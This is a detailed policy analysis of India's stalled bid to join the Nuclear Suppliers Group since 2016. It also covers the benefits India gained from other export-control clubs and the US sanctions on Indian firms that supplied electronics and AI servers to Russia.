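India caused part of the delay itself. It had not sent the IAEA an adherence letter in the proper form, and India Writes maintains that India could not apply without one. The NSG's published rules are less strict and treat earlier adherence as one factor for members to weigh. The Observer Research Foundation (2016), a Delhi think tank, blamed the government that Narendra Modi replaced in 2014 for talking about membership but never applying. Its commentary is openly partisan, but it offers the plausible explanation that India's 2010 law on nuclear accidents had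 made foreign reactors so hard to buy that the government may have seen little point in joining.

The same commentary explains why India wanted to join the NSG when it could already trade. The NSG could in theory withdraw the 2008 waiver or change its terms, and as a member India could veto any such change. India also had reasons to move quickly. President Obama supported India but would leave office in January 2017, his successor might have other priorities at that year's plenary, and by 2018 Modi's government would be preparing for an election.

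When India applied, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no agreed policy for candidates outside the NPT. Hibbs (2016) had argued three months earlier, in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, that it needed one.

### A factor or a prerequisite

The NSG publishes a list of factors that its members should consider, "among others", when a government asks to join. According to the current text, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a new member should:

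- be able to supply goods on the group's control lists, or have them pass through its territory;
- follow the group's guidelines;
- have export control laws that put the guidelines into effect;
- be a party to the NPT, to one of five regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, or to "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement", comply fully with it and, "as appropriate", accept full-scope safeguards;
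- support international efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

India could claim to meet every factor except the one on treaties. Its supporters relied on the wording that members "should" consider the factors. IDSA's *India, the NSG, and the Chinese Impasse* (2016) quotes the 2011 American paper, which argued that the procedure "does not require that a candidate meet all of the stated criteria". According to Biswas, the paper added that each member decides case by case and that admitting one country sets no precedent for others. India also pointed to the 2008 waiver, in which the members said their decision would contribute to the "widest possible implementation" of the NPT's aims.

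China read the same list differently. Its ambassador in Vienna called membership of the NPT "one of the prerequisite factors", and Chinese officials later described it as mandatory and the most important of five standards.

The published text supports India on the narrow point that NPT membership is not compulsory, because it only lists factors to consider and names alternatives to the treaty. But the alternatives do not help India. The regional treaties are open to countries in those regions that have given up nuclear weapons, and an "equivalent" agreement would presumably require the same. Argentina and Brazil satisfied this factor when they entered the NSG before joining the NPT, because they belonged to the Latin American treaty. Members would have to set the factor aside to admit India.

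The legal argument settled little in practice. Admission requires consensus, so any member can block an applicant over any factor it considers decisive. China could keep blocking India by treating NPT membership as a prerequisite, without persuading the other members that it was one.

### From the applications to Seoul

Sources disagree on when India applied. India Writes gives 10 May, the day after India sent its adherence letter to the IAEA. The Indian foreign ministry gave 12 May, and Kimball gives 15 May. Pakistan sent its adherence letter on 18 May and applied the next day.

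Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who then chaired the NSG and now heads the IAEA, thought that the first applications from nuclear-armed states outside the NPT deserved a special meeting. On 19 May members were called to an extraordinary plenary in Vienna on 9 June. On 3 June the American secretary of state, John Kerry, wrote to several governments he believed had doubts. He asked them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission", a smaller request than asking for their support.

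Four days later the Chinese ambassador, Shi Zhongjun, wrote to Grossi objecting to any formal discussion of the applications, either in Vienna or at the regular plenary in Seoul. He wrote that the members needed more discussion before they could review the participation of any particular state outside the NPT. China was therefore trying to keep the members from taking up the applications, which it would have had to veto.

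Modi visited Switzerland in early June and secured a promise of support for India's bid. His foreign secretary, S. Jaishankar, made an unannounced trip to Beijing and then went to Seoul to lobby delegations, since India could not attend the plenary. On 23 June Modi raised the bid with President Xi Jinping at a regional summit in Tashkent. Britain, France and Russia backed India, as did Canada, one of its main uranium suppliers.

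Grossi said afterwards that he had gone to Seoul thinking the members could decide there. But the incoming chair, Song Young-wan of South Korea, left the applications off the agenda. India Writes repeats reports that he did so under Chinese pressure.

### The Seoul plenary

The members met on 23 and 24 June. China spent five hours on the first day raising procedural objections, according to The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames ‘One Country’ for Tripping It Up*. The Observer Research Foundation reports that China then agreed to discuss India's application on condition that the plenary would take no decision. The members talked for three hours that night and again the next morning, but found no way forward. Their public statement said that discussions on the "Technical, Legal and Political Aspects" of participation by states outside the NPT would continue, and declared firm support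 for the treaty.

China and India then gave opposing accounts. India's foreign ministry blamed "procedural hurdles persistently raised by one country", according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*. China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, told reporters that India's membership had never been on the agenda and that the rule about the NPT belonged to the whole group. A Chinese spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said it therefore made no sense to say that China had objected to India's entry. Her claim was only formally true, because China had worked to keep the application off the agenda.

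If the Observer Research Foundation is right about the condition, no speech that night could have changed the result. Governments that disliked India's application could raise mild questions and leave the refusal to China, while others could praise India without consequence. The speeches are therefore weak evidence of how the members would have voted.

The same commentary divides the members into camps. About 40 wanted to admit India at once. Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland wanted to announce India's entry and the membership criteria together. New Zealand and Ireland wanted to set the criteria first and then announce that India met them. South Africa wavered between these two positions, Turkey stayed neutral, and China refused to admit India unless it joined the NPT. The commentary claims that everyone except China accepted that a country could respect the treaty without signing it, and that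 India was the only applicant that would have met the criteria under discussion.

### Counting the doubters

The number of governments that doubted India's case depends on what one counts.

| Governments | Source of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indian foreign ministry | China, which resisted even a discussion |
| 6 | The Wire | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey, which questioned the process |
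| 7 or 8 | Unnamed sources in The Wire | Governments that wanted a transparent, non-discriminatory process |
| 8 | Observer Research Foundation | China and the seven others outside the camp that would admit India at once |
| 10 | The 48 members less the 38 that the unnamed sources said backed India | Everyone who had not promised support, including China |
| 18 | The 48 members less the 30 or so that spoke for India on 23 June | Everyone who did not speak for India, including silent supporters |

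The figures differ mainly because governments that asked for criteria first could be counted as supporters or as doubters. India counted them as supporters. Its spokesman, Vikas Swarup, argued that a government opposed to India's entry would have no reason to raise questions about the process. But asking for a better process is also a polite way to refuse, especially when another member is certain to be blamed. Kimball's diplomatic sources said that several governments that had publicly backed India joined China in calling for more consultations. Switzerland promised Modi its support that same month, then questioned the process in Seoul.

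A low count of objectors helped India by leaving China isolated, so China gained from a higher one. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thought the demand for criteria meant that Beijing, which dislikes acting alone, had company. China was still the only government that refused to consider India at all. If it had agreed, the remaining doubters might have given way as the objectors did in 2008, when no small state was willing to hold out against the main suppliers.

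Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland had led objections to the 2008 waiver and questioned the process again in 2016. The role of the United States had changed more. Bush had telephoned the Chinese president himself in 2008, but The Wire reported that in Seoul in 2016 Washington was largely invisible and India did most of the lobbying. The Observer Research Foundation added that the United States had less influence over China than in 2008.

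### China's two steps and Grossi's draft

After Seoul the members asked Grossi to find out from every government what it would accept. China proposed a two-step approach. After talks with India on 13 September 2016, its foreign ministry said that the group should first agree on "a non-discriminatory formula applicable to all the non-NPT states" and then consider individual countries. The members discussed this approach in Vienna on 11 November. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016) reported that they had begun to discuss the options seriously but were not yet ready to agree.

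China had not said whether it would accept a formula that left out the NPT. Its statement of 11 November required any formula to respect the treaty as the cornerstone of the system. If China still required membership of the treaty, the only formula the first step could produce was for India and Pakistan to join it. India could have accepted the two steps only if China meant to drop its condition. India Writes suggested that it might, because China would not want to be isolated once the other 47 members had agreed, but China was never in that position.

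On 6 December Grossi circulated a two-page draft and asked for comments within six days. It took the form of an exchange of notes in which an applicant outside the NPT would confirm nine commitments and understandings. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* published the full list, and its implications differ greatly between applicants.

| Commitment in the draft | India | Pakistan |
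|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian nuclear sites strictly from the rest | Has had a separation plan since 2006 | Would need a comparable plan |
| Declare all present and future civilian sites to the IAEA | Began listing sites in 2009 | Would need a declaration |
| Put declared civilian sites under safeguards | Has had an agreement since 2008 | Accepts inspection of particular sites, such as the Chashma reactors |
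| Have an Additional Protocol that covers civilian sites | In force since 2014, but mainly about exports | Has none |
| Keep imported items, and anything derived from them, out of uninspected sites | Already a condition of the 2008 waiver | Could promise this |
| Not test nuclear weapons | Has a moratorium, which it can reverse | Has a moratorium, which it can reverse |
| Describe its policy in support of the test ban treaty | Has not signed, but could write a description | Has not signed, but could write a description |
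| Support disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy | Could agree | Could agree |
| Join a consensus of all other members on another applicant from outside the NPT | Would give up a veto over Pakistan | Would give up a veto over India |

The Arms Control Association concluded that the draft required nothing of India beyond its 2008 promises. That is nearly right, but the wording went slightly further on two points. The draft referred to a commitment not to test, whereas India had offered a voluntary moratorium. It also referred to sites that the IAEA and the applicant would determine together, whereas India had kept the sole right to decide which future reactors were civilian. An Indian government might have objected to either change.

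Under the draft, if any member tested a nuclear weapon or broke its safeguards agreement, the group would hold consultations, which "can result" in an end to nuclear trade and the loss of membership. The Arms Control Association wanted these penalties to be automatic, and compared the draft unfavourably with the nuclear agreement Japan had just signed with India, which provided for automatic suspension after a test. Because the group decides by consensus, a member that had tested could presumably block its own expulsion, as could any friendly member.

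### Why every test favoured someone

Pakistan rejected the draft before officially seeing it. On 28 December a foreign ministry spokesman said that the draft reportedly turned India's 2008 exemption into a general rule, which would be "clearly discriminatory", but that Pakistan supported membership criteria in principle (*Export Group Mulls Membership Terms*, Arms Control Today, 2017).

The complaint had some merit. The draft used the same wording for both countries, but it described steps India had already taken to win the waiver. India could have answered most of Grossi's questions immediately, while Pakistan would have had to negotiate with the IAEA for years. Even as a member, Pakistan would have needed its own exemption from full-scope safeguards to buy reactors. Without one, it would have been helping to write guidelines that barred sales to it.

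Grossi had nevertheless made some allowance for Pakistan. His draft left out India's promise to support a treaty ending production of nuclear material for weapons. According to India Writes, that commitment would probably have been Pakistan's greatest difficulty. In December 2012 Pakistan had cast the only vote against a UN resolution calling for such a treaty.

Other admission tests would give different results for India and Pakistan. Requiring the NPT would keep both out for as long as they had nuclear weapons. Judging applicants on their export record would favour India, because the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Krepon pointed out that if applicants only had to bring their current controls up to the NSG's standard, the members would have to "let proliferation bygones be bygones" and Pakistan could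 qualify too.

Krepon called the demand for NPT membership a "canard" and proposed a broader test of what applicants did to support the treaty's aims. They would have to sign and ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, allow negotiations on nuclear material to begin, and take steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He acknowledged that this would move the goalposts for India, but argued that growing arsenals were already moving them every day.

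Several members also suggested making signature of the test ban treaty a criterion, though India had refused to sign it for twenty years. The Arms Control Association supported this because every NSG member had already signed, and it noted that India or Pakistan could sign and then withdraw if the other resumed testing. This was probably the fairest of the proposed criteria, because neither country met it and either could do so without giving up its weapons.

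An India Writes article, first published by IDSA, set out limits on what India could accept. The group's members could not ask India to stop producing nuclear material for weapons, to classify all its power reactors as civilian, or to do anything that some members did not do themselves. Under the last limit, India could have refused to ratify the test ban treaty, which the United States and China had signed but not ratified, but it would have found it harder to refuse to sign. The article also said that no criterion should harm India's national security, which left room for refusal.

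All the governments involved knew which applicant each test would help, so choosing a test largely meant choosing between the applicants. In its 2011 paper, the United States had tried to avoid this by treating each admission as a separate case. That approach suited India, but the members asking for criteria distrusted it. Kimball's sources described wide concern in Vienna and Seoul about admitting India for political reasons.

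### The objections and the replies

Members' most common objection was that India's entry would harm the NPT. Membership would go further than the waiver had, because a country outside the treaty could then help write, and veto, the rules that support the treaty. The Arms Control Association feared that other states would conclude that the rules "just do not apply to nuclear-armed states".

Ayres, in *Joining the Club*, disagreed with eighteen non-proliferation experts who had opposed an exception for India. She thought the legal changes India had made to take part in the non-proliferation system were a net gain. IDSA adds that India had ratified a stronger convention on protecting nuclear material and set up a team to counter nuclear smuggling. But India took these steps without being a member, so they are evidence of its reliability and do not show what admitting it would add.

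France helped found the NSG while it was outside the NPT. In the mid-1970s a French company had agreed to build Pakistan a plant that could separate 100 to 200 kg of plutonium a year, and France ended the contract in 1978. IDSA credits France's association with the NSG for the cancellation, though American pressure also had much to do with it. The case suggests that admitting a supplier that is outside the treaty can be safer than excluding it. The precedent applies less well to India, which had already adopted the NSG's guidelines and had no such sale to cancel.

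A second objection concerned India's status. The guidelines require safeguards on exports to any "non-nuclear-weapon State", a term taken from the NPT. One member's representative told Kimball that admitting India would force the group to reconsider who counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The members faced the same problem in 2008 and solved it by agreeing that the waiver did not recognise India as one, and they could do the same for membership. The guidelines cover exports to members as well as outsiders, so India could join and still buy under its waiver, and its legal status would not change. The political effect would be harder to contain, since India would be the first nuclear-armed state to join the group without either belonging to the NPT or qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state under it.

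The third objection was that India, once inside, would keep Pakistan out for good. The last clause of Grossi's draft addressed this only weakly. It was an understanding, in a group whose rules are not legally binding, and it applied only once all the other members had agreed on the "merits" of the later applicant. India could delay by finding one government that shared its doubts. Other members had been unable to stop China's later reactor sales to Pakistan, which showed how weak such understandings are.

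China also argued that admitting India alone would upset the strategic balance in South Asia. IDSA answered that the application concerned electricity, not weapons. A seat would not change how much fuel India could buy, so China's argument was in effect an objection to the 2008 waiver, which China had allowed.

### The bid since 2017

The members discussed non-NPT states again at their June 2017 plenary in Bern, where, Kimball reported, China and others continued to object. They held another informal meeting on criteria in Vienna that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG Renews Membership Debate*. No agreement followed, and in March 2022 the association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* described the group as still divided over India.

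Since then the applications have almost disappeared from the NSG's public documents. In *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), on the Cape Town plenary of July 2025, the chair called the NPT the cornerstone of non-proliferation and welcomed the growing number of states that follow the guidelines, but did not mention applicants. The history that the NSG updated in April 2026 describes the work of each plenary from 2016 to 2025, including Seoul, but does not mention the Indian and Pakistani bids. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered on behalf of the chair at the NPT review conference that May, mentions revised control lists, workshops with industry and outreach to African states.

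The group has not admitted anyone else either. The latest member that the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists is Serbia, which joined in 2013.

Friendly governments continue to express support for India's bid. The United States reaffirmed its backing in a joint statement by President Biden and Modi in September 2023. India Gazette reported that during Modi's visit to Slovakia in June 2026, a joint statement reaffirmed the Slovak government's "constructive approach" to India's membership. The newspaper treated this as support, though the phrase is not a promise to vote for India. Such statements are easy to make while China blocks consensus, and they do not show that any government that had doubts in 2016 has changed its position.

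China has not publicly withdrawn its condition. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the review conference in May 2026 that the NPT must remain the cornerstone of the system and criticised countries that applied double standards, according to Global Times' *China calls for high vigilance against Japan's negative moves* (2026). He was criticising Japan and the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear submarines, and the report does not mention India. Still, a government that presents itself as the treaty's defender would find it awkward to admit a country that has never signed it.

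### What the refusal costs India

The 2008 waiver already allows India to buy reactors and fuel, so the refusal has not cut it off from nuclear trade. In 2016 its foreign ministry argued that an early decision would have helped India meet its climate pledge that 40 per cent of its generating capacity would be non-fossil by 2030. The argument was weak because membership would not have changed the nuclear accident liability law that was deterring American reactor suppliers.

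The group is also less likely to revoke the waiver than supporters of the bid suggested. Doing so would require consensus, and Russia or France, which hope to sell India reactors, could block it.

New rules are a greater risk to India. As a member, it could have blocked the 2011 rule that barred it from buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. India also had no vote in the members' five-year review of some of their arrangements for enrichment technology, which ended in 2024 without changes.

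India also does not receive the members' denial notices, so an Indian official considering a sale may not know that Germany or Japan has turned down the same buyer. This hurts the members too, since a buyer they have refused could try India next. India can reduce this risk by asking friendly governments, but it would only learn what they choose to share.

Pressing the application could have harmed India more than leaving it unresolved. India Writes quotes a former foreign secretary, closely involved in the 2008 negotiations, who warned that a debate on criteria for all non-NPT states could reopen the terms of the waiver. He advised India to protect the waiver rather than "push hard for membership" if that danger arose. India has not had to make that choice during the stalemate, because no general criteria exist and the 2008 terms still stand.

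## What India gained from membership, and how it has enforced the controls

Membership of three clubs gave India a vote on their lists and guidelines. Most of the material gains came from the United States, which moved India into categories with looser export licensing. This began five years before India joined any club, so membership can explain only part of the change. India also took on a duty to enforce the controls. Its enforcement record came into dispute after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when Indian companies sold Russia electronics that the United States and the EU were trying to keep from it.

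| Gain | What it rested on | Likely without membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from three restrictive Country Groups; nine organisations off the Entity List (2011) | The agreement between Obama and Singh in 2010 | Yes, since India was not yet a member |
| No licence for many crime-control and regional-stability goods (2015) | India's steps against unlicensed re-export | Yes, for the same reason |
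| A policy of generally approving licences (2017) | Defence partnership | Probably |
| No licence for a broad class of national-security goods (2018) | Wassenaar membership | Probably not |
| Country Group A:5 (2018) | Three memberships and the defence partnership | Uncertain |
| Longer-range BrahMos missiles (from 2016) | MTCR membership | Probably not |
| MQ-9B drones (contract in 2024) | American drone policy and the defence partnership | Probably |

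### How the United States reclassified India

American export rules give each controlled product one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which reasons require a licence for which country. The rules also sort countries into Country Groups, with club members and other favoured partners in the A groups and countries that raise particular concerns in the D groups. Exporters check the groups to see whether they can use a licence exception, a standing permission to ship certain goods without applying for a licence.

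On 25 January 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, took India out of the D groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. It added India to A:2, the group for MTCR members, more than five years before India joined. The bureau justified this by India's adherence to the MTCR guidelines (Federal Register 2011). It also took nine organisations off the Entity List: the missile maker Bharat Dynamics, four defence research establishments and four space agency centres.

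These changes freed less trade than the new labels suggest. Exporters no longer needed a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item just because it was going to an Indian rocket programme, unless they knew the rocket would deliver weapons of mass destruction. Some medical products and some goods controlled for chemical and biological reasons also became licence-free. But the most sensitive nuclear-related goods still needed a licence, and so did items on the MTCR's list, which needed one for every country except Canada. Export Law Blog's *U.S. Implemented India Export Reforms Today* (2011) noted that organisations under India's Department of Atomic Energy remained on the Entity List.

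In January 2015, the United States stopped requiring licences for many exports to India that it controlled for crime-control and regional-stability reasons. Steptoe's *Commerce Department Eases Certain Export Controls on India* explains that India had first taken steps to stop anyone re-exporting such American goods without an Indian licence. India thus gained access by changing its own rules, before it belonged to any export control club.

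In January 2017, when India belonged only to the MTCR, the bureau announced that it would generally approve licences for many exports to India. According to Akin Gump's *U.S.-India Partnership*, the policy removed no licence requirement. It had the same scope as Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception designed for trade with close US allies, which India could not yet use on the same terms. The law firm traces the policy to defence agreements from 2010 onwards, which Congress had endorsed in its defence law for 2017.

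The largest change took effect on 3 August 2018, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved India from Country Group A:6 to A:5, making it the 37th country there (*U.S.-India Major Defense Partners*, 2018). Members of A:5 qualify for the fullest version of the STA license exception, which covers goods controlled for several reasons at once. The bureau based the move on India's three club memberships and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which Obama had granted in June 2016.

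The same rule ended the licence requirement for a broad class of national-security goods. *Exporting to India Is Getting Easier*, a note for exporters, lists optical equipment, lasers, sensors, electronic components and materials among them and links the change to Wassenaar membership. The bureau had used India as its worked example of a country for which such goods needed a licence, and it replaced India with Chad.

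Wassenaar membership may therefore well have caused the second change, although the United States does not treat every member the same way. Its group for Wassenaar members leaves out Malta, Russia and Ukraine, and its group for NSG members leaves out China.

India's A:5 status owed more to its partnership with the United States than to its club memberships. The United States usually reserved this level of Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) for countries in all four clubs, according to FreightWaves' *Arms export controls earn India license exception*, but India received it while belonging to only three. South Africa also belongs to three, and it stayed in A:6. The American interest was partly commercial. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Elevates India's Defense Trade Status* (2018) noted that the change would help American arms manufacturers compete in the Indian market. That summer, Congress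 also made an allowance for India in a law that punishes buyers of Russian weapons, a concession unrelated to the clubs.

Because India is not in the NSG, it still lacks the exemption from licences for many nuclear-related goods that the United States gives countries in its NSG group. Country Group A:5 now also matters for AI chips, because a 2026 American rule on them relies on the Country Groups.

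### How much trade uses the new status

The American commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced the STA decision in July 2018 and said it gave India the same access as NATO allies, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Lawder and Brunnstrom, in *U.S. eases export controls for high-tech sales to India*, reported his estimate that the change would have affected about $9.7 billion of Indian purchases over the previous seven years, or roughly $1.4 billion a year.

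Very little trade has actually used India's new STA status. *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* (Bhandari 2024) puts this trade at around $7.7 million in 2022, about half of one per cent of Ross's yearly figure. American goods exports to India that year totalled $47.2 billion.

Bhandari blames the complexity of the rules and poor awareness of them. Some companies may also never try to buy a sensitive item because they assume the United States will refuse, and the figures for licences and exceptions would not include that lost trade. STA also requires its own paperwork, and an exporter has to set up a programme before it saves any time. A company that ships a few parts a year may find an ordinary licence easier.

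The 2018 rule may also have made STA less necessary by freeing many goods from licences altogether, but the evidence for this is weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* shows $3.3 billion of listed goods shipped without any licence, but the ten largest categories were lightly controlled products, such as civil aircraft, telecommunications equipment and ordinary computers, that had not needed the rule to ship without one.

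| American exports to India, 2022 | Value | Share of exports to India | Share of American exports worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an individual licence | $187.4 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Under any licence exception | $444.2 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Listed goods needing no licence | $3.3 billion | 7.1% | 9.6% |

Encryption products accounted for $366.9 million of the trade under exceptions, using an exception open to most countries. Exporters applied for 1,226 licences for India, worth $1.4 billion. The bureau approved 1,027 of them (83.8 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent worldwide), denied four, and presumably returned most of the others without a decision. Military aircraft parts were the most common item on the approved licences, so companies were still applying one sale at a time in the field where the defence partnership was closest.

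The big fall in licensing came before India joined any club. By Bhandari's figures, the share of American exports to India that required a licence dropped from 25 per cent in 1999 to 0.1 per cent in 2008, though the 1999 share was unusually high because of the 1998 sanctions. Processing was no faster after India had joined three clubs and been promoted to A:5. The bureau took an average of 33 days to process an Indian application in 2007 and 37 days in 2022.

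The United States can also reduce the benefits of A:5 status. Changes to STA proposed in 2024 would have stopped A:5 countries from receiving drone software under the exception, leaving them no better off than A:6 countries in that respect. Bhandari did not think the proposal was aimed at India. India did not receive the further relaxations that the United States made for AUKUS, its defence pact with Australia and Britain.

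### Drones and cruise missiles

In October 2024 India signed a contract to buy 31 MQ-9B drones, made by the American company General Atomics, for about $3.5 billion. The drone is well above the MTCR's Category I threshold, so the presumption against exporting it still applied after India joined.

The Trump administration removed that obstacle in July 2020, when it decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as less restricted Category II items. Taiwan, which belongs to none of the four clubs, has also bought the MQ-9B. Membership may have mattered earlier, because the United States agreed to offer India an unarmed naval version in 2017, a year after India joined and before the policy changed. By the time India signed the contract, the defence partnership was probably enough without membership.

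The BrahMos cruise missile is better evidence that India gained from joining the MTCR. India and its co-producer, Russia, had kept the missile's range to 290 km, just under the regime's 300 km threshold. Within months of India's admission they agreed to extend the range, and in March 2017 India tested a version that could fly about 450 km. India's partnership with the United States cannot explain this change, because India produces the missile with Russia.

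Even here, membership changed attitudes more than rules. BrahMos carries a warhead of 200 to 300 kg, well below the Category I payload threshold, so Russia could probably have approved a longer-range version for India before 2016 as a Category II export, but it chose to wait until India had joined. The Clinton administration had worried in 1993 about this kind of generosity between members.

India has also begun to export the BrahMos missile. The Philippines ordered it in January 2022 for about $375 million and received the first missiles in April 2024. The export version keeps the 290 km range, so the complete missile would be off the MTCR's control list whether or not India was a member. Membership may have reassured buyers and other governments, but the sale also needed a customer worried about China and the consent of Russia, which co-developed the missile.

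### India as chair of the Wassenaar Arrangement

India chaired the Wassenaar plenary in 2023. The chair rotates every year, according to the WTO, and India took over from Ireland, one of the last governments to accept the nuclear waiver in 2008. As chair, India ran the meetings of a club that had once denied it technology, but it did not control the lists. A separate Experts Group, which had a Mexican chair that year, prepares changes to the lists, and all 42 members have to agree on them.

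The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) lists several changes that members adopted in Vienna on 30 November. They added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components, updated controls on high-performance electronics, and clarified the entries for sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption. They also revised their guidance on transporting arms between third countries and a list of questions for companies to ask themselves before exporting. The statement does not attribute any of these changes to India.

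The members could not agree on the controls that mattered most to the United States and its allies. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that Russia blocked American proposals on quantum technology. The Dutch trade minister expected Russia to also block controls on machines for making advanced chips. An Indian chair could not override a Russian veto, and there is no public evidence that India tried to change Russia's mind.

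India could claim a clearer achievement in outreach. In June 2023 it hosted a technical briefing in Vienna to explain recent changes to the lists to non-members, the first such briefing since 2018. The foreign ministry's spokesman called it a "key initiative" of India's term (ANI, *India Hosts Technical Briefing for 20 Outreach Nations in Vienna*, 2023). According to Brockmann and Héau, nearly 20 non-member countries attended, including some major arms exporters and importers.

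Holding the chair also had some diplomatic value. By 2023 Russia would accept only a few governments as chair of the three clubs it belongs to, and Brazil chaired both the MTCR and the NSG for much of the same period. India was acceptable to both Russia and the Western members, and it handed over smoothly to Italy on 1 January 2024. The MTCR, by contrast, apparently had no agreement on who would follow Brazil.

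Brazil used its term at the MTCR to argue for a balance between controlling missile technology and letting countries obtain it for legitimate purposes. The 2023 Wassenaar chair's statement under India contains no similar argument, though India might have made one given its own history. The chair's statements under Italy in 2024 and Japan in 2025 open with almost the same words as India's. The members reviewed pending membership applications under India and admitted nobody.

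### How India applies its own controls

On paper, DGFT's harmonised list holds Indian exporters to much the same rules as exporters in other member countries. The public record shows much less clearly how often India refuses a licence or prosecutes an exporter.

More is known about efforts to educate companies. India and the United States set up a Strategic Trade Dialogue in March 2023, which has since led to workshops in Bengaluru, New Delhi and other cities. According to Bhandari, the workshops were mainly meant to teach Indian companies about American export rules. This helps companies that buy American goods, and warns them that American law may still apply to the goods after they reach India.

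One criminal case over exports to Russia did reach the courts, but in the United States. Clifford Chance's *Red Flags and Blacklists* (2025) reports that the Justice Department indicted an Indian national in November 2024 for conspiring to export controlled aviation goods.

### Electronics for Russia

The United States had first acted against individual companies. In November 2023 it penalised Si2 Microsystems for supplying American integrated circuits to Russia without authorisation, and in February 2024 it acted against Crynofist Aviation for using deceptive methods to send American goods there. BW Businessworld's *How US Sanctions Against Russia Affect Indian Businesses* describes both cases as precursors to what happened that autumn.

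On 30 October 2024 the Treasury and State Departments sanctioned nearly 400 companies and people in more than a dozen countries. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) covered 275 of them in 17 jurisdictions. Such sanctions freeze a company's American assets and cut it off from the American financial system, which can lead other banks and suppliers to avoid it.

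The number of Indian targets depends on which agencies' measures are included. Clifford Chance counts 15 Indian companies among the 275 targets. PTI's *Looking Forward to Working Closely with Incoming US Administration* gives 19 companies and two individuals, evidently including the State Department's separate designations. ISSI (2024), a research institute in Islamabad, counts 28 companies by adding the Commerce Department's measures from the same week.

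American officials were mainly concerned with microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools. Both are on a list of high-priority goods that the United States drew up with the EU, Britain and Japan, according to the U.S. State Department's *New Measures Targeting Third-Country Enablers Supporting Russia's Military-Industrial Base* (2024). The department accused one Indian company, Ascend Aviation, of sending more than 700 shipments, according to Business Today's *US sanctions 400 entities, individuals including Indian ones* (2024). A year later the EU imposed its own export restrictions on Ascend and two other Indian companies.

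The case closest to today's chip controls involved a Mumbai drug company, Shreya Life Sciences. In a Bloomberg investigation, *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used commercial trade data to trace 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers from the company to Russia between April and August 2024. They found specifications for 998 of the servers, which contained Nvidia's H100, then one of the leading chips for training AI models. Each server of this model holds eight H100s, so the 998 would have carried about 8,000. Both the United States and the EU restricted the sale of these servers to Russia.

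The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* reports that about $300 million worth of servers went to two Russian trading companies. The trade data therefore show where the servers were sent, but not who used them or whether any reached the Russian armed forces. Shreya did not respond to the allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*. The Treasury sanctioned Shreya and other companies three days after the report appeared.

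### Why India and its partners disagreed

On 2 November 2024 Randhir Jaiswal, the foreign ministry's spokesman, replied that India understood the transactions and companies to be "not in violation of Indian laws". BW Businessworld's *Sanctioned Firms by US Not in Violation of Indian Law* quotes him listing India's membership of Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the MTCR as evidence of its good standing. Eight years earlier, India had cited its export record to argue for admission.

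Jaiswal's tone was mild. He said that the ministry was in touch with American officials and was working to make Indian companies more aware of the rules that applied to them, including new measures that might affect them. The Wire noticed that he did not repeat India's long-standing objection to sanctions imposed by individual countries. According to LexBlog's *US-India discussion on Sanctions*, a junior foreign minister told parliament on 20 December that the companies had broken neither Indian law nor the rules of the three clubs. At a meeting between the two governments, the American side had pointed the companies to the procedure for getting off the sanctions list.

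ISSI took the reply as proof that India's controls were weak, since they had allowed the exports. Pakistan is India's rival for a seat in the NSG, so the institute had an interest in that conclusion, but its argument is still worth addressing. If Indian law permitted the sales, either the goods needed no Indian licence or India had granted one.

The first possibility would reveal a gap between the clubs' lists and the allies' wartime lists. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan restricted exports of many everyday components to Russia because its weapons factories needed them, but no club had agreed to the same restrictions. India's powers to stop an unlisted export come mainly from its law on weapons of mass destruction, so they are poorly suited to parts for conventional arms. The gap could hardly explain every server, though, because very powerful computers are on Wassenaar's list.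 For those, the second possibility matters more. If India licensed them, it judged Russia to be an acceptable buyer. If it did not, some exporters may have broken Indian law, and Jaiswal's statement would be wrong about them.

Wassenaar gives its members no way to settle such a dispute. Unlike COCOM, it names no adversary, and its members agreed only to guard against "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere. India did not have to report dual-use sales to Russia, a fellow member, and the others could not declare Russia a dangerous destination without Russia's consent. A government could follow the control list and the reporting rules and still supply a country that most other members were trying to isolate.

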